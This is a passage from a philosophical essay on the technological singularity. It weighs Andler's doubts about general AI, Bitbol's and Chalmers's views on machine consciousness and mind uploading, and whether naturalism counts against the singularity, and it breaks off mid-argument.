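| Prospect | Andler's answer |
|---|---|
| A machine with intelligence in the human sense | The idea makes no sense |
| A machine that can replace a person in any cognitive process | Not by solving more and more problems, and never perfectly |
| Superintelligence | He doubts it, and thinks it would probably never cross certain limits |
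| Overpowered AI that bypasses the human level | Possible within years or decades |
| An intelligence explosion | The chapter with Khamassi does not discuss it |

Andler therefore holds that the question is ill-formed when it concerns human intelligence in a machine, and his answer is "not by this road" when it concerns general AI. He does not say that the singularity in Chalmers's core sense will never occur. The overpowered AI he describes could even help bring one about if it were better than people at designing AI.

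### Chalmers's reply: "build them in"

Chalmers had answered a similar objection long before Andler published his book. Three contributors to the 2012 symposium feared that AI would leave out something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield named understanding, the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen named embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn named culture.

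Chalmers replied that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing. Anyone who prefers to equate it with understanding can make the same argument, in which people create a machine that understands as much as they do, and machines with greater understanding create others that understand still more. If bodies and culture are crucial, AI can "simply build them in". Engineers could give the AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or emulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. He thought this might take more resources but would otherwise leave the argument unchanged.

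Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. His only reason was that values require a rich environment, so Chalmers answered that an AI in a rich environment would not have this difficulty.

If "build them in" means adding a missing part, it does not address Andler's point. He thinks intelligence does not lie in any component of the mind or any combination of them, so engineers could not install a sense of situations next to memory and vision. He also does not think a robotic body would be enough. He told Forestier that a robot coupled to an AI is not an organism and would lack the vital, emotional bond that people have with their own bodies.

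Emulation is harder for Andler to answer because it requires no list of parts. If engineers copied the host's whole brain and simulated her body, her family and the aunt, the copy would turn the situation into a problem in much the same way as she does. Andler could say that the copy is not intelligent because it is not human, but he also says that intelligence is a norm that applies to behaviour, and the copy behaves as she does. He would have to add that the norm applies only to beings who have something at stake in their own lives.

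Chalmers could accept this addition without weakening his argument. He defines intelligence by outputs, and Andler's distinction does not show that a system with nothing at stake could never produce them.

Andler could also deny that anyone will build such a copy. He told Forestier that artificial biology is infinitely far from the real thing and that some results seem to indicate that silicon-based life is impossible, though he admitted he had not kept up with the field. He was more hopeful when he spoke to Bacaro, predicting that AI and artificial life would come together within thirty years and might open up entirely new perspectives.

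### Conjectures, forecasts and a humanoid robot

Andler expected AI to solve an ever wider range of problems, and it has. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) describes six papers in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. It proved the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

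A month earlier, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Its research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) explains that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

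These conjectures were problems in Andler's strict sense, precise questions with answers that others can check, so the proofs do not refute his distinction. But they count against his doubts about how far current methods could go. In his 2023 talk, he said that the leading AI scientists agreed that AI would reach a plateau without some new insight. Two years later, he and Khamassi questioned whether "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps, really reason. They described these models as improved language models, not a new kind of system. If that is also true of the models that found these proofs, the existing approach could go much further than he thought. Another of the chapter's examples is also out of date, because current models no longer answer that thirty shirts take thirty hours to dry in the sun if five shirts take five hours.

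The proofs also resemble the overpowered AI that Andler and Khamassi imagine, since mathematicians had tried and failed to settle both questions. Unlike with that AI, however, people can follow how the answer is reached. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

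Andler's claim that problem-solving is only part of intellectual life finds support even in mathematics, where problems are clearest. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, September 2026) is a joint declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They consider solving problems only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. But they were describing the purpose of mathematics, not permanent limits on what machines can do.

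Forecasting is closer to dealing with a situation than to solving a problem. A forecaster asked whether a government will fall by the end of August isn't given a list of relevant facts, and has to decide whether a minister's illness matters more than a bad poll. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that is open to people and machines and that no AI had won before.

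In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people must always pick out the relevant features for a machine. Andler can still reply that people wrote the questions, set the deadlines and defined what would count as a "yes". The bots worked out what was relevant to each question but did not have to decide which questions were worth asking.

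Physical action also tests common sense. Andler and Khamassi ask whether a man 1.90 metres tall who weighs 120 kilograms could carry a solid wooden table for eight with a pot holding ten litres of water on top. He would need to be strong, and he would also struggle to keep a long table level while holding it by the middle. They argue that people learn such things by handling objects, and that AI will have to do so too.

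The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid and gave them ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. It was unreliable, and the test took place in a simulation, but Andler's distinction gives no reason to expect the score to stay at 61, since each task was a problem the testers had already defined.

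A better test of Andler's view would be to put a machine in charge of a household for a month, without a list of tasks, and then ask the family how well it had coped. By Andler's account, the family could give reasons for their judgments and would often agree. If families regularly judged that machines had coped as well as people do, he would have to accept that machines can deal with situations, or say that dealing with a situation requires something that doesn't affect behaviour.

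## Bitbol and Chalmers on artificial consciousness and uploading

A machine might one day handle every situation as well as a person does and still feel nothing. That would not prevent a singularity in Chalmers's core sense, but it would ruin one of transhumanism's main hopes, that people will escape death by moving their minds into computers. If a computer carries on a dead woman's conversations but has no experiences, she has not survived in it, even if her family enjoy talking to it.

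Chalmers divides the question of whether he would survive uploading into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be him. He is fairly confident that it would be conscious but unsure whether it would be him. Michel Bitbol thinks that people who ask how a brain or a computer could produce consciousness have already misunderstood what consciousness is.

### The hard problem

Ned Block distinguished two kinds of consciousness. In *Science sans conscience ?*, a review of a book by Bitbol, Forest explains them with the example of a bat. A bat that swerves to avoid an obstacle is conscious of the obstacle in the sense that it can use information about it. Block calls this access consciousness, and anyone can detect it by watching the bat. Phenomenal consciousness is what the flight is like for the bat, if it is like anything, and watching does not seem to reveal that.

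Chalmers calls the difficulty of explaining why brain processes come with phenomenal consciousness the "hard problem". Explaining how the brain tells red from green is easy by comparison, because researchers only have to find the mechanism that does it. Chalmers illustrates the difference with the philosopher Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, but she does not know what it is like to see red. Nobody has a "consciousness meter" that could settle such questions directly.

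Bitbol agrees that physical science leaves this gap. Chalmers concludes that experience is a feature of the world in addition to its physical features, and asks which physical systems have it. Bitbol concludes that people had already made a mistake when they began to treat experience as one more thing in the world.

### What every inquiry takes for granted

Bitbol qualified as a doctor and earned a doctorate in physics before turning to philosophy. Forestier (2014), in a summary named after Bitbol's 2014 book *La conscience a-t-elle une origine ?*, reports that Bitbol worked closely in the 1990s with Francisco Varela, a biologist who wanted neuroscientists to study experience from the inside as carefully as they study the brain.

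The book's central argument is that anyone who investigates the origin of consciousness must already be conscious. A scientist who argues that consciousness comes from matter relies on experience to read the instruments and follow the reasoning. Bitbol (2008), in *Is Consciousness primary?*, earlier called consciousness "methodologically primary" for this reason, and used the history of the thermometer to show how scientists come to overlook it.

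People first judged heat by touch, and they could disagree about whether a liquid was hot. They also noticed that liquids expand when they get hotter, and they built thermometers with scales fixed by the freezing and boiling of water. Because people agreed about the readings more often than about how things felt, physicists gave the readings priority. They later explained why touch is unreliable, since what we feel depends on how quickly heat passes between an object and the skin. The remark "I feel hot", made in a room at 5°C, became a purely subjective statement that nobody could dispute and that had no bearing on the temperature, even though physicists still have to see the thermometer to read it.

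Bitbol thinks all objective science develops like this. Scientists keep the parts of experience they can agree on, mainly structures and relations, and set the rest aside. Because this succeeds, they forget that they started from experience, and they try to explain it with something they extracted from it, such as a description of neurons. This mistake is like drawing a landscape in pencil and then searching the drawing for the green of the hills.

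Bitbol thinks this mistake is so easy to make because of the natural attitude, the phenomenologist Edmund Husserl's term for our everyday habit of treating the world and our own minds as objects that are already there to be described. The habit is useful for practical tasks such as crossing a road, but when philosophers extend it to consciousness, they look for consciousness among the objects, and physical things come to seem more real than the experience through which we know them.

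Bitbol denies that consciousness is an object of any kind. An object stays the same when nobody is attending to it, but experience exists only as someone's present experience. He considers consciousness to be the fact that anything appears at all, not one appearance among others. He therefore thinks Dennett was wrong to suggest that it might be an illusion, since having an illusion is a way of being conscious.

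Bitbol also borrows Husserl's contrast between objects and experiences. We see a house from one side at a time, and walking round the back may reveal that it is only a film set. A pain cannot turn out to be fake, because feeling it is all there is to having it. Physics describes things by their relations. To say that a particle has an electric charge, for example, is to say how it and other particles affect each other. Bitbol thinks it utterly implausible that anyone could explain experience by such relations.

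Forest objects that the study of breathing also presupposes breathing, and nobody thinks this undermines the physiology of the lungs. The comparison is imperfect, because all scientific evidence comes through experience, while a physiologist's evidence isn't made of breaths. Eye specialists are a better example, since they study eyes by looking at them and have still explained a great deal about how eyes work. Something we need in order to make a discovery therefore doesn't have to be more fundamental than what we discover.

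Bitbol partly accepts this. He says his arguments do not show that experience is the basic stuff of the world, and he declines to replace materialism with a rival theory. But then the fact that inquiry presupposes consciousness cannot show that consciousness has no physical basis, so his case has to rest on the failure of attempts to find one.

Forest also objects to the role of meditation in the 2014 book. Bitbol argues that what people believe about consciousness depends on their state of consciousness, and that in a state like Varela's the hard problem disappears. Forest answers that a drug might persuade him that a drop of water is conscious, but it would not give him a reason to believe it. He also worries that Bitbol could tell any critic who was still unconvinced to meditate more.

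### Correlates and the horizon

Neuroscientists look for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies particular experiences. Bitbol uses colour to explain why he thinks this search will never address the hard problem. Two centuries ago, physicists could claim that colour was simply the wavelength of light, but this matched people's reports poorly because different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same. The match improved when researchers found three types of colour-sensitive cell in the retina, and again when they found columns of cells in the visual cortex that respond to colour. A further region, V4-V8, matched people's reports more closely still, even when the light changed or a shadow fell across the scene.

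At each stage, researchers explained more about which colours people see and when, but no more about why the firing of these cells should feel like anything. Bitbol compares a scientist who expects to find the answer by continuing this way to someone trying to walk to the horizon.

We do not know that this problem recedes by its nature, as a horizon does, so the comparison assumes what it needs to show. It is also unfair to some of the research. Forest points out that we experience an apple as green and round together, so a theory of how attention joins colour to shape explains something about experience itself. Bitbol can accept that such theories explain the structure of experience and still say that they do not explain why there is experience at all.

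Bitbol also has more detailed doubts about the correlates of consciousness. To find them, researchers need to know when a person is conscious, and they usually rely on what the person reports. Experiments with anaesthetics suggest that this is risky. As the dose rose, volunteers first lost some of their sense of pain, then the ability to remember events later, although they still answered questions. At higher doses they stopped responding, but events during the anaesthesia still influenced their later reactions. A silent patient may therefore have had experiences that left no memory. Forest, who rejects much of the book, admires Bitbol's chapter on this problem.

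A computer's fluent conversation does not prove that it feels anything, just as a patient's silence does not prove that the patient feels nothing. Bitbol thinks every outward test of consciousness is weak, and that in practice we treat others as conscious because they are like us and we empathise with them. But a sceptic who relies on this argument also has no test to show that a robot is unconscious.

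### *La conscience artificielle*

In *La conscience artificielle*, Bitbol (2025) applies his critique to machines. The book expands a 2018 article, whose subtitle, "a critique thought and lived", he shortened to "a lived critique". He presents artificial consciousness from an AI's perspective before giving his own view. Over several chapters, he then describes how the natural attitude projects consciousness outwards and inwards, how theorists keep postponing a full understanding of it, and how neuroscientists avoid the problem. He then asks what an artificial consciousness built in the same spirit would look like.

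The tenth chapter is called "Four strategies for (not) confronting the problem of the phenomenal consciousness of robots". Four responses that Bitbol criticised in 2008 show what he means by avoiding a problem while appearing to confront it:

- Some researchers say that the hard problem will solve itself once they have solved enough easy ones. He answers with the comparison to the horizon.
- Others call the problem unscientific and set it aside. He replies that people still live with the gap between brain science and their own experience, so dismissing it leaves them divided.
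- Functionalists say that the right organisation is enough for experience, whatever the system consists of. He thinks experiments on the brain count against them.
- Panpsychists say that all matter has some experience. He answers that it is no easier to understand why an atom should have experience than why a brain should, and that nobody can say how the tiny experiences combine into ours.

Bitbol returns to the last difficulty in the book's next chapter, where he asks how elements of phenomenal consciousness could combine. He next discusses a quantum version of the double-aspect theory, which treats mind and matter as two sides of one underlying reality, and then two attempts to derive consciousness from quantum physics.

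The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff argue that consciousness depends on a quantum process in the brain. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a combination of several states at once, and measuring it seems to reduce it to one of them. Penrose and Hameroff suppose that gravity causes this reduction without any measurement, that no computer could reproduce the process, and that it takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. They also suppose that conscious thought does something no computer could do, and conclude that it arises from these reductions. If they are right, an ordinary computer running a copy of someone's brain would not be conscious, although a machine that used the same quantum process might be.

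The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum combinations in microtubules would break down far too quickly to matter, since an experience that someone can report lasts at least 25 milliseconds. Hameroff's group replied that how quickly they break down depends on the microtubules' surroundings, and Bitbol does not consider Tegmark's objection fatal. Bitbol's own objection is that quantum mechanics may only predict what people will observe when they interact with their surroundings, rather than describe an independent world. In that case, the reduction is a change in our predictions and cannot generate anyone's experience. Physicists who believe that the reduction really happens will not accept this, so his objection depends on his interpretation of quantum mechanics.

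The other attempt is by Federico Faggin, who helped design the first commercial microprocessor, and the physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano. They propose that a system's experience is its quantum state, which is private because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

In the last part of the book, Bitbol moves from what is inside a robot to what people and robots might share. He asks whether an *alter ego*, another self, could be an "alter-robot", and whether people and robots could enter the same field of "inter-experience". This approach fits a point he took earlier from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, that we take other people's minds for granted in living with them rather than proving they exist. The second-to-last chapter proposes a new animism, the attitude of treating things other than people and animals as fellow beings.

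Bitbol seems to regard the project of artificial consciousness as misconceived rather than impossible. He titles one chapter "Sense and nonsense in the quest for an artificial consciousness", and afterwards he asks whether robots could share our experience, which he would have little reason to do if he had already ruled it out. He also declines to adopt a theory of what consciousness is, so he has no premise from which to conclude that artificial consciousness is impossible.

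None of the book's twenty chapter titles mentions the singularity, transhumanism or uploading. Bitbol's arguments are a much stronger challenge to the hope of living on in a computer than to the prediction of an intelligence explosion.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers agrees with Bitbol that a full description of what a brain does would not logically imply that the brain has experiences. We can describe without contradiction a "zombie" that behaves exactly as we do but feels nothing. When he discusses uploading, however, Chalmers asks whether such a being could exist under the laws of our world, and he argues that it almost certainly could not.

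Chalmers argues that nobody knows how silicon chips or neurons could be conscious, and that we know of no difference between them that would explain why only neurons can be. He therefore thinks we should assume that both can be, unless someone finds such a difference.

His main argument concerns a system that he calls a functional isomorph of a brain. For every neuron it has an artificial part that responds to the same inputs with the same outputs, and the parts are connected in the same way. If necessary, it copies the components inside the neurons as well. Chalmers imagines tiny devices that each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place, until no neurons are left. The patient behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that she is conscious. The argument then runs:

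1. If the final system is not conscious, her consciousness must have either vanished all at once or faded gradually.
2. If it vanished at once, the replacement of a single part removed all of it. We can divide that part into ten smaller ones and replace them in turn. Either her consciousness fades over the ten, or one of them removes all of it, and we can divide that one too. In the end, the loss of a whole mind depends on one minute component, which is extremely unlikely.
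3. If it faded, there was a stage at which she had only part of her former experience. She might have seen in black and white while praising the red of a sunset, and sincerely believed that nothing had changed. A conscious person with a normally functioning mind would then be completely wrong about her own experience, which is also implausible.
4. So her consciousness probably remained complete, and the final system is conscious.

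This is the argument from fading qualia. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of the sunset.

The third step is the weakest, because people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. But they also bump into furniture, and brain damage explains their mistake. The woman in Chalmers's example has no such impairment and would catch a red ball as easily as before.

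Searle imagined a more frightening possibility, in which the patient knows that she is going blind but hears her own voice say that she can see perfectly. For this to happen, she would have to start thinking "I am going blind" while everything her brain did stayed the same. This is logically possible, but it would separate thought from the brain much more drastically than most biological theorists want.

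Chalmers also uses a related argument, "dancing qualia", to argue that the experiences would be of the same kind. Suppose a silicon copy of part of your brain made you see blue where your neurons made you see red. If a surgeon installed a switch between the two, flipping it would change your experience from red to blue and back without your ever noticing. Chalmers finds this as hard to believe as fading qualia.

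Chalmers concludes that consciousness is an organisational invariant, which means that any two systems with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. He puts consciousness in the same class as being a computer, which depends only on organisation, so a simulated computer is a computer. Wetness, by contrast, depends on water, so a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

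The argument assumes that an artificial part could do everything relevant that a neuron does. Susan Greenfield doubted this in the 2012 symposium because neurons constantly adapt to new situations. Chalmers replied that a simulation could include the chemistry that makes them adapt, which would take more detail but be no different in principle. The copy would only have to stay within the range of the brain's ordinary fluctuations.

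### The view from inside

Bitbol would object to how Chalmers sets up the thought experiment, before considering whether consciousness would vanish or fade. Chalmers again adopts the natural attitude, describing the patient's experience from outside, as if it were a quantity in her head that surgeons might preserve, reduce or remove. This also makes the experiment useless as a test, since the surgeons can observe only her words and behaviour, which Chalmers stipulates never change. He more or less concedes this. He expects that people with partly artificial brains would convince nearly everyone that they were conscious, but admits that they could still logically be zombies.

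One reply to Bitbol is to imagine the operation from the patient's point of view. If you woke with a silicon brain and the sky looked as blue as ever, you would know that you still had experiences. Bitbol could still ask how you knew that your experience had not changed, since your memory of the sky before the operation would also be in silicon. But he could not object that you had taken an outside view of your own experience.

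Chalmers can also reply that the correlations between brain activity and experience would be very surprising if experience did not depend in some regular way on what neurons do. Electrical stimulation of V4-V8 can make people see colours, and Forestier mentions injuries that break up a person's experience of movement, colour and shape. Bitbol answers that the influence runs in both directions, because asking someone to imagine a coloured surface changes the activity of V4-V8. This answer is weak, since the request reaches the person through her ears and brain, and her imagining may also be a brain process.

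Bitbol's experimental objections to functionalism are not decisive either. Some people with synaesthesia see a colour when they hear a particular word. Bitbol argues that hearing a word and looking at a coloured object have very different functions but can produce the same experience, so function cannot determine experience. However, the visual area V4-V8 is active in both cases. If the neurons there are doing the same thing, Chalmers's theory leads us to expect the same colour. The objection therefore works only against functionalists who consider the brain's general task rather than what every neuron does.

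Bitbol also cites Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which the brain activity preceding a movement began several hundred milliseconds before people said they had decided to move. He takes this to suggest that consciousness has no function in such decisions, though he mentions that the delay might only be the time people needed to notice the position of a clock hand. Even if consciousness has no such function, organisational invariance could still be true, because a given organisation could always be accompanied by experience that causes nothing.

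Bitbol also criticises Chalmers's attempt to solve the hard problem. Chalmers once suggested that matter or information might have a hidden "proto-experiential" property that physics does not describe. Bitbol calls this circular because it explains experience by assuming something we can describe only in terms of experience. According to Forestier, Bitbol thinks Chalmers, who accepts the problem, and Dennett, who tries to dissolve it, share a confusion. Both rely on language to pose the question without recognising that language is part of the difficulty.

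The charge of circularity is fair, but it does not affect the argument about uploading, which concerns only when consciousness occurs, not why. People knew that water boils when heated long before anyone could explain boiling. Chalmers could be right that the same organisation always comes with the same experience even if Bitbol is right that nobody will ever understand the connection. To refute Chalmers, Bitbol would need a reason to think that this regularity holds for neurons but not for silicon.

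### Biological accounts

Several scientists have recently tried to supply such a reason. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, 2025) describes three of their accounts, all of which deny that today's AI systems are conscious. Chalmers's replacement argument does not show that these systems are conscious, since a language model is not a copy of anyone's brain. In 2023 he thought language models probably lacked enough recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to earlier stages, and an adequate way to make information available throughout the system. But he saw no barrier in principle to machines that had both.

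The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that anyone can separate the functions relevant to consciousness from the living processes that perform them. A neuron passes on signals, but it also takes in energy and keeps itself alive. A chip with the same outputs would not do this, so Seth thinks the patient's new brain might lack something essential. Chalmers could reply that if self-maintenance matters, engineers should copy it too. Seth does not rule out conscious machines, but thinks they would have to resemble living things.

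Dean Buonomano, another neuroscientist, argues that a digital computer could not have our sense of time passing, because it proceeds in steps and someone could pause it for a week without affecting the result. The brain changes continuously, and he allows that a machine with continuous dynamics might have that sense. His view suggests that uploading someone with chips that worked in real time alongside living neurons might preserve her consciousness, but running the same brain as software in discrete steps would not.

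Milinković and Aru raise a more serious difficulty for the thought experiment. They argue that computation in the brain cannot be divided into separate levels, because molecules, cells and whole networks continually shape one another. If so, surgeons may have no part with a fixed set of inputs and outputs to replace. Chalmers allows for replacements smaller than a neuron, but the smaller the parts have to be, the closer the "silicon" brain comes to being an ordinary one.

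Dror and colleagues point out that Milinković and Aru have not shown why these features should be necessary for consciousness, since they might merely be how living things happen to achieve it. They suggest that individuality, which they define in terms of information, may be what matters about life. An individual carries information from its past into its future and maintains a distinction between itself and its surroundings. A machine might do this without being alive in the ordinary sense.

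None of these accounts rules out conscious machines altogether. But if one of them is correct, uploading a person to an ordinary digital computer would produce only a very good imitation of that person.

### Would the upload be the same person?

A conscious upload might not be the person who was uploaded. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin with the same conscious states as him. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. Two people can therefore have the same organisation, so organisational invariance does not guarantee that anyone survives uploading.

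Suppose that a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts an upload. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's friends and possessions, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. This suggests a pessimistic argument:

1. If the scan leaves the brain unharmed, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If he is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.
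3. So Dave does not survive a scan that destroys his brain.

An optimist could reject the second premise and say that a person survives as whatever continues him most closely, so Dave survives as DigiDave only if BioDave is gone. But then Dave's survival would depend on what happened to somebody else. Chalmers prefers a reply based on the philosopher Derek Parfit's discussion of people who divide. If surgeons put the two halves of Dave's brain into separate bodies, neither resulting person would be identical to Dave, since they would not be identical to each other. Still, Dave might survive as both in the sense that matters to him, and he might survive a harmless scan in the same way.

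The case for optimism starts with gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, so that Dave₁ is the person after one month and Dave₁₀₀ is entirely artificial. If no single replacement turns him into someone else, then

$$\text{Dave} = \text{Dave}_1 = \text{Dave}_2 = \dots = \text{Dave}_{100}$$

Anyone who denies this must say that replacing 1 per cent of a brain can end a person's existence, or that Dave dies gradually. Either answer raises the worry that the ordinary loss of neurons and replacement of matter are killing us too. Chalmers then speeds up the process from years to hours, minutes, seconds and finally an instant, when it amounts to a scan that destroys the brain. If Dave survives the slow version, it is hard to say at what speed he would no longer survive.

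Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best answer is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owners replace one plank at a time remains the same ship, but a replica built from scratch is a different one. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected that uploading would require a person to jump from one place to another without passing through the points between. Chalmers replied that a university can make such a jump when a decree moves it to another town, and that gradual uploading involves no jump anyway. Barry Dainton, who thinks that people survive as long as their stream of consciousness or the potential for it continues, accepts gradual uploading but not the destructive kind.

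Philosophers disagree about similar cases. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teletransporter that destroyed her body and built a duplicate from new matter. Another 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that she would die.

Chalmers suspects that part of the disagreement is about whether survival is a deep fact. On the "further-fact" view, we could know everything about Dave's brain and DigiDave's states of mind and still not know whether Dave had survived. On the "deflationary" view, there is nothing more to know. Memories, bodies and streams of consciousness continue to various degrees, and we can only ask how much we should care about each.

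| Form of uploading | If survival is a further fact | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement | Plausibly survival | Close to as good as ordinary survival |
| Instant scan that destroys the brain | Unclear | Reasonably close to as good |
| Reconstruction from records | Unclear | Reasonably close to as good |

In 2010 Chalmers did not choose between the two views, but in his reply to the symposium he was somewhat more sympathetic to the deflationary one. He suspected that on this view our special concern for our own future is irrational, or at least unsupported by reason, though he found the concern impossible to give up. If the view is right, uploading could offer transhumanists something almost as good as going to sleep and waking up, but only because waking up does not involve the deep kind of survival we suppose it does.

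Chalmers says he would happily accept gradual uploading but would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain. He fears that neither will be available in his lifetime. In that case, he could have his brain frozen or hope that someone will reconstruct him from recordings, writings and medical data. He plans to keep writing about uploading in the hope that our successors will bring him back "if only to prove me wrong". Such records are so incomplete that reconstruction would probably require a superintelligence, so this route to immortality depends on the singularity more than the others do.

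## Whether naturalism counts against the singularity

Naturalism seems to favour the singularity. If the brain is a natural system whose parts obey laws, people can in principle build something that matches it, and Chalmers's emulation argument starts from this idea. But one can also argue that the singularity will never occur as long as the people working towards it are naturalists, because the methods of natural science leave out something that an artificial mind would need.

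Floridi, Andler and Bitbol do not argue this, so the strongest case for it has to be a reconstruction:

1. A singularity requires artificial minds that understand or experience things.
2. To build such minds, people need a theory of which physical organisation is enough for understanding or experience.
3. Naturalistic science describes only structure and function, meaning how things are arranged and what they do.
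4. No description of structure and function settles which systems understand or experience anything.
5. So no naturalistic research programme will produce a singularity.

Several writers have defended parts of this. Robert K. Logan's 2017 essay, collected in *AI and the Singularity*, calls consciousness "an Essential Condition for the Singularity" in its title. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* predicts that computational AI will keep failing to replicate the human mind, and the first reason it lists is that computers lack phenomenal consciousness. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say in *Why machines do not understand* that machines will never have a will or consciousness because nobody can model these mathematically. Bitbol's critique of objective science supports the claim that descriptions of structure and function leave out experience.

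A naturalist can accept this argument without contradiction, because its conclusion is about research, not about what the mind is made of.

### Which premises survive

The premise that a singularity requires minds with experience is reasonable if the singularity is supposed to let people live on in computers, but not if it is an intelligence explosion, which requires only machines that are good at designing machines.

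A defender of the argument could say that machines without understanding will eventually stop improving as designers. But then understanding affects what a machine can do, so a description of functions can include it. The argument therefore uses "understanding" both for something that helps a designer, which shows up in performance, and for something science cannot describe, which a machine might lack and still design brilliantly.

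The premise that builders need a theory is also doubtful. Evolution produced every mind we know of without one. Chalmers made a similar point in his reply to Aleksander's claim that designers would need complete knowledge of themselves.

People brewed beer for thousands of years before they knew what yeast was, and they could tell by tasting it whether they had succeeded. Someone who built a machine hoping it would have experiences would have no comparable way to check.

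Philosophers disagree about whether explaining the brain's structure and function leaves questions about consciousness open. Dennett thought that once scientists have explained everything a brain does, nothing about consciousness remains to be explained. Chalmers thinks something does remain, but he is confident that a machine organised like a brain would be conscious. Dennett found this combination puzzling. He liked Chalmers's arguments about the gradual replacement of neurons and wondered why they had not persuaded Chalmers that nothing remains to be explained.

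Chalmers answered that those arguments show only that a brain and its functional copy are in the same position. If nobody can deduce experience from a description of neurons, the same is true of chips, and the gap is equally large in both cases. He summed this up as "epistemic gap in, epistemic gap out". He added that Kurzweil also accepts the gap. Kurzweil says it takes a "leap of faith" to regard even other people as conscious, but he thinks machines that seem conscious will almost certainly be conscious.

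The main weakness in the reconstructed argument is that the gap concerns what people can deduce. Brains are conscious despite the gap, so it gives no reason to think that machines could not be.

A weaker conclusion still holds. If an account of structure and function leaves out experience, a science limited to such accounts will never prove that a machine has experiences. That matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to upload herself, but it does not prevent an intelligence explosion. It also does not show that nobody will build a conscious machine, since someone might build one without knowing it.

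### Andler's critical naturalism

Andler wrote about the limits of naturalism several years before his book on AI. In *La silhouette de l'humain* (2016), he defends naturalism as an attitude. Reviewing the book in *Faut-il être naturaliste ?*, Cova (2016) explains why Andler does not defend it as a doctrine.

Naturalism is the doctrine that nature is all there is. Andler thinks it implies that people can know reality only in the way they know natural things, and that knowing is itself a natural process. But he finds no decisive argument for or against it. The success of the natural sciences so far does not guarantee that they will succeed everywhere, and the difficulty of finding a place in nature for rationality and norms may not be permanent. He concludes that the facts will never settle whether naturalism is true.

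The naturalist attitude consists of two maxims. The first is to distrust any apparent division of the world into two separate orders of things. The second is to take a closer look, using the resources that have made the natural sciences successful. Someone with this attitude who wondered why people feel guilt would try experiments and brain scans before declaring guilt beyond science. Andler recommends this attitude because it leads to active and fruitful research.

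Andler examines three naturalistic fields: cognitive neuroscience, evolutionary psychology and classical cognitive science, which treats thinking as computation. He often criticises their dominant theories for dividing the mind into separate faculties, such as vision, language and reasoning, when nothing guarantees that it divides this way. According to Cova, Andler finds no reason at present to think that such research will ever explain the whole mind as part of nature, but he thinks it has taught us a great deal. He therefore considers it equally reasonable to be a naturalist or not to be one, but irresponsible to reject naturalistic research. A "critical" naturalist supports the research but is ready to question it.

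Cova objects that Andler misdescribes today's naturalists. Andler portrays them as wanting to absorb the human sciences into the natural sciences, but Cova thinks they often want only to connect the two. He says that in autism research, for example, naturalists usually want to combine several levels of analysis, while their opponents, often psychoanalysts, are reluctant to revise their theories in light of the natural sciences. If Cova is right, the reconstructed argument may also describe naturalism too narrowly. A naturalistic science of the mind could study people's reports of their experiences alongside their neural activity, though this would still not show whether a machine's reports were true.

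Critical naturalism gives little reason to believe in any limit on AI. It finds no reason to expect that science will explain the whole mind, but this does not imply that science will fail. Even if it did fail, people might still build a mind they could not explain. Andler's criticism of separate faculties is more relevant to AI, because engineers who wrote one program for each faculty might never produce a mind. But this is more of a problem for older AI than for a general-purpose model trained as a single system. His later doubts about AI rest on his claim that intelligence is a norm and not a process, a claim that a critical naturalist may accept or reject.

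### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith offer the most detailed argument for "never" from within naturalism. Landgrebe and Smith accept that everything in reality is subject to the laws of physics. They nevertheless say that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general abilities of a crow, let alone those of a person. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

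1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires technology at least as intelligent as human beings.
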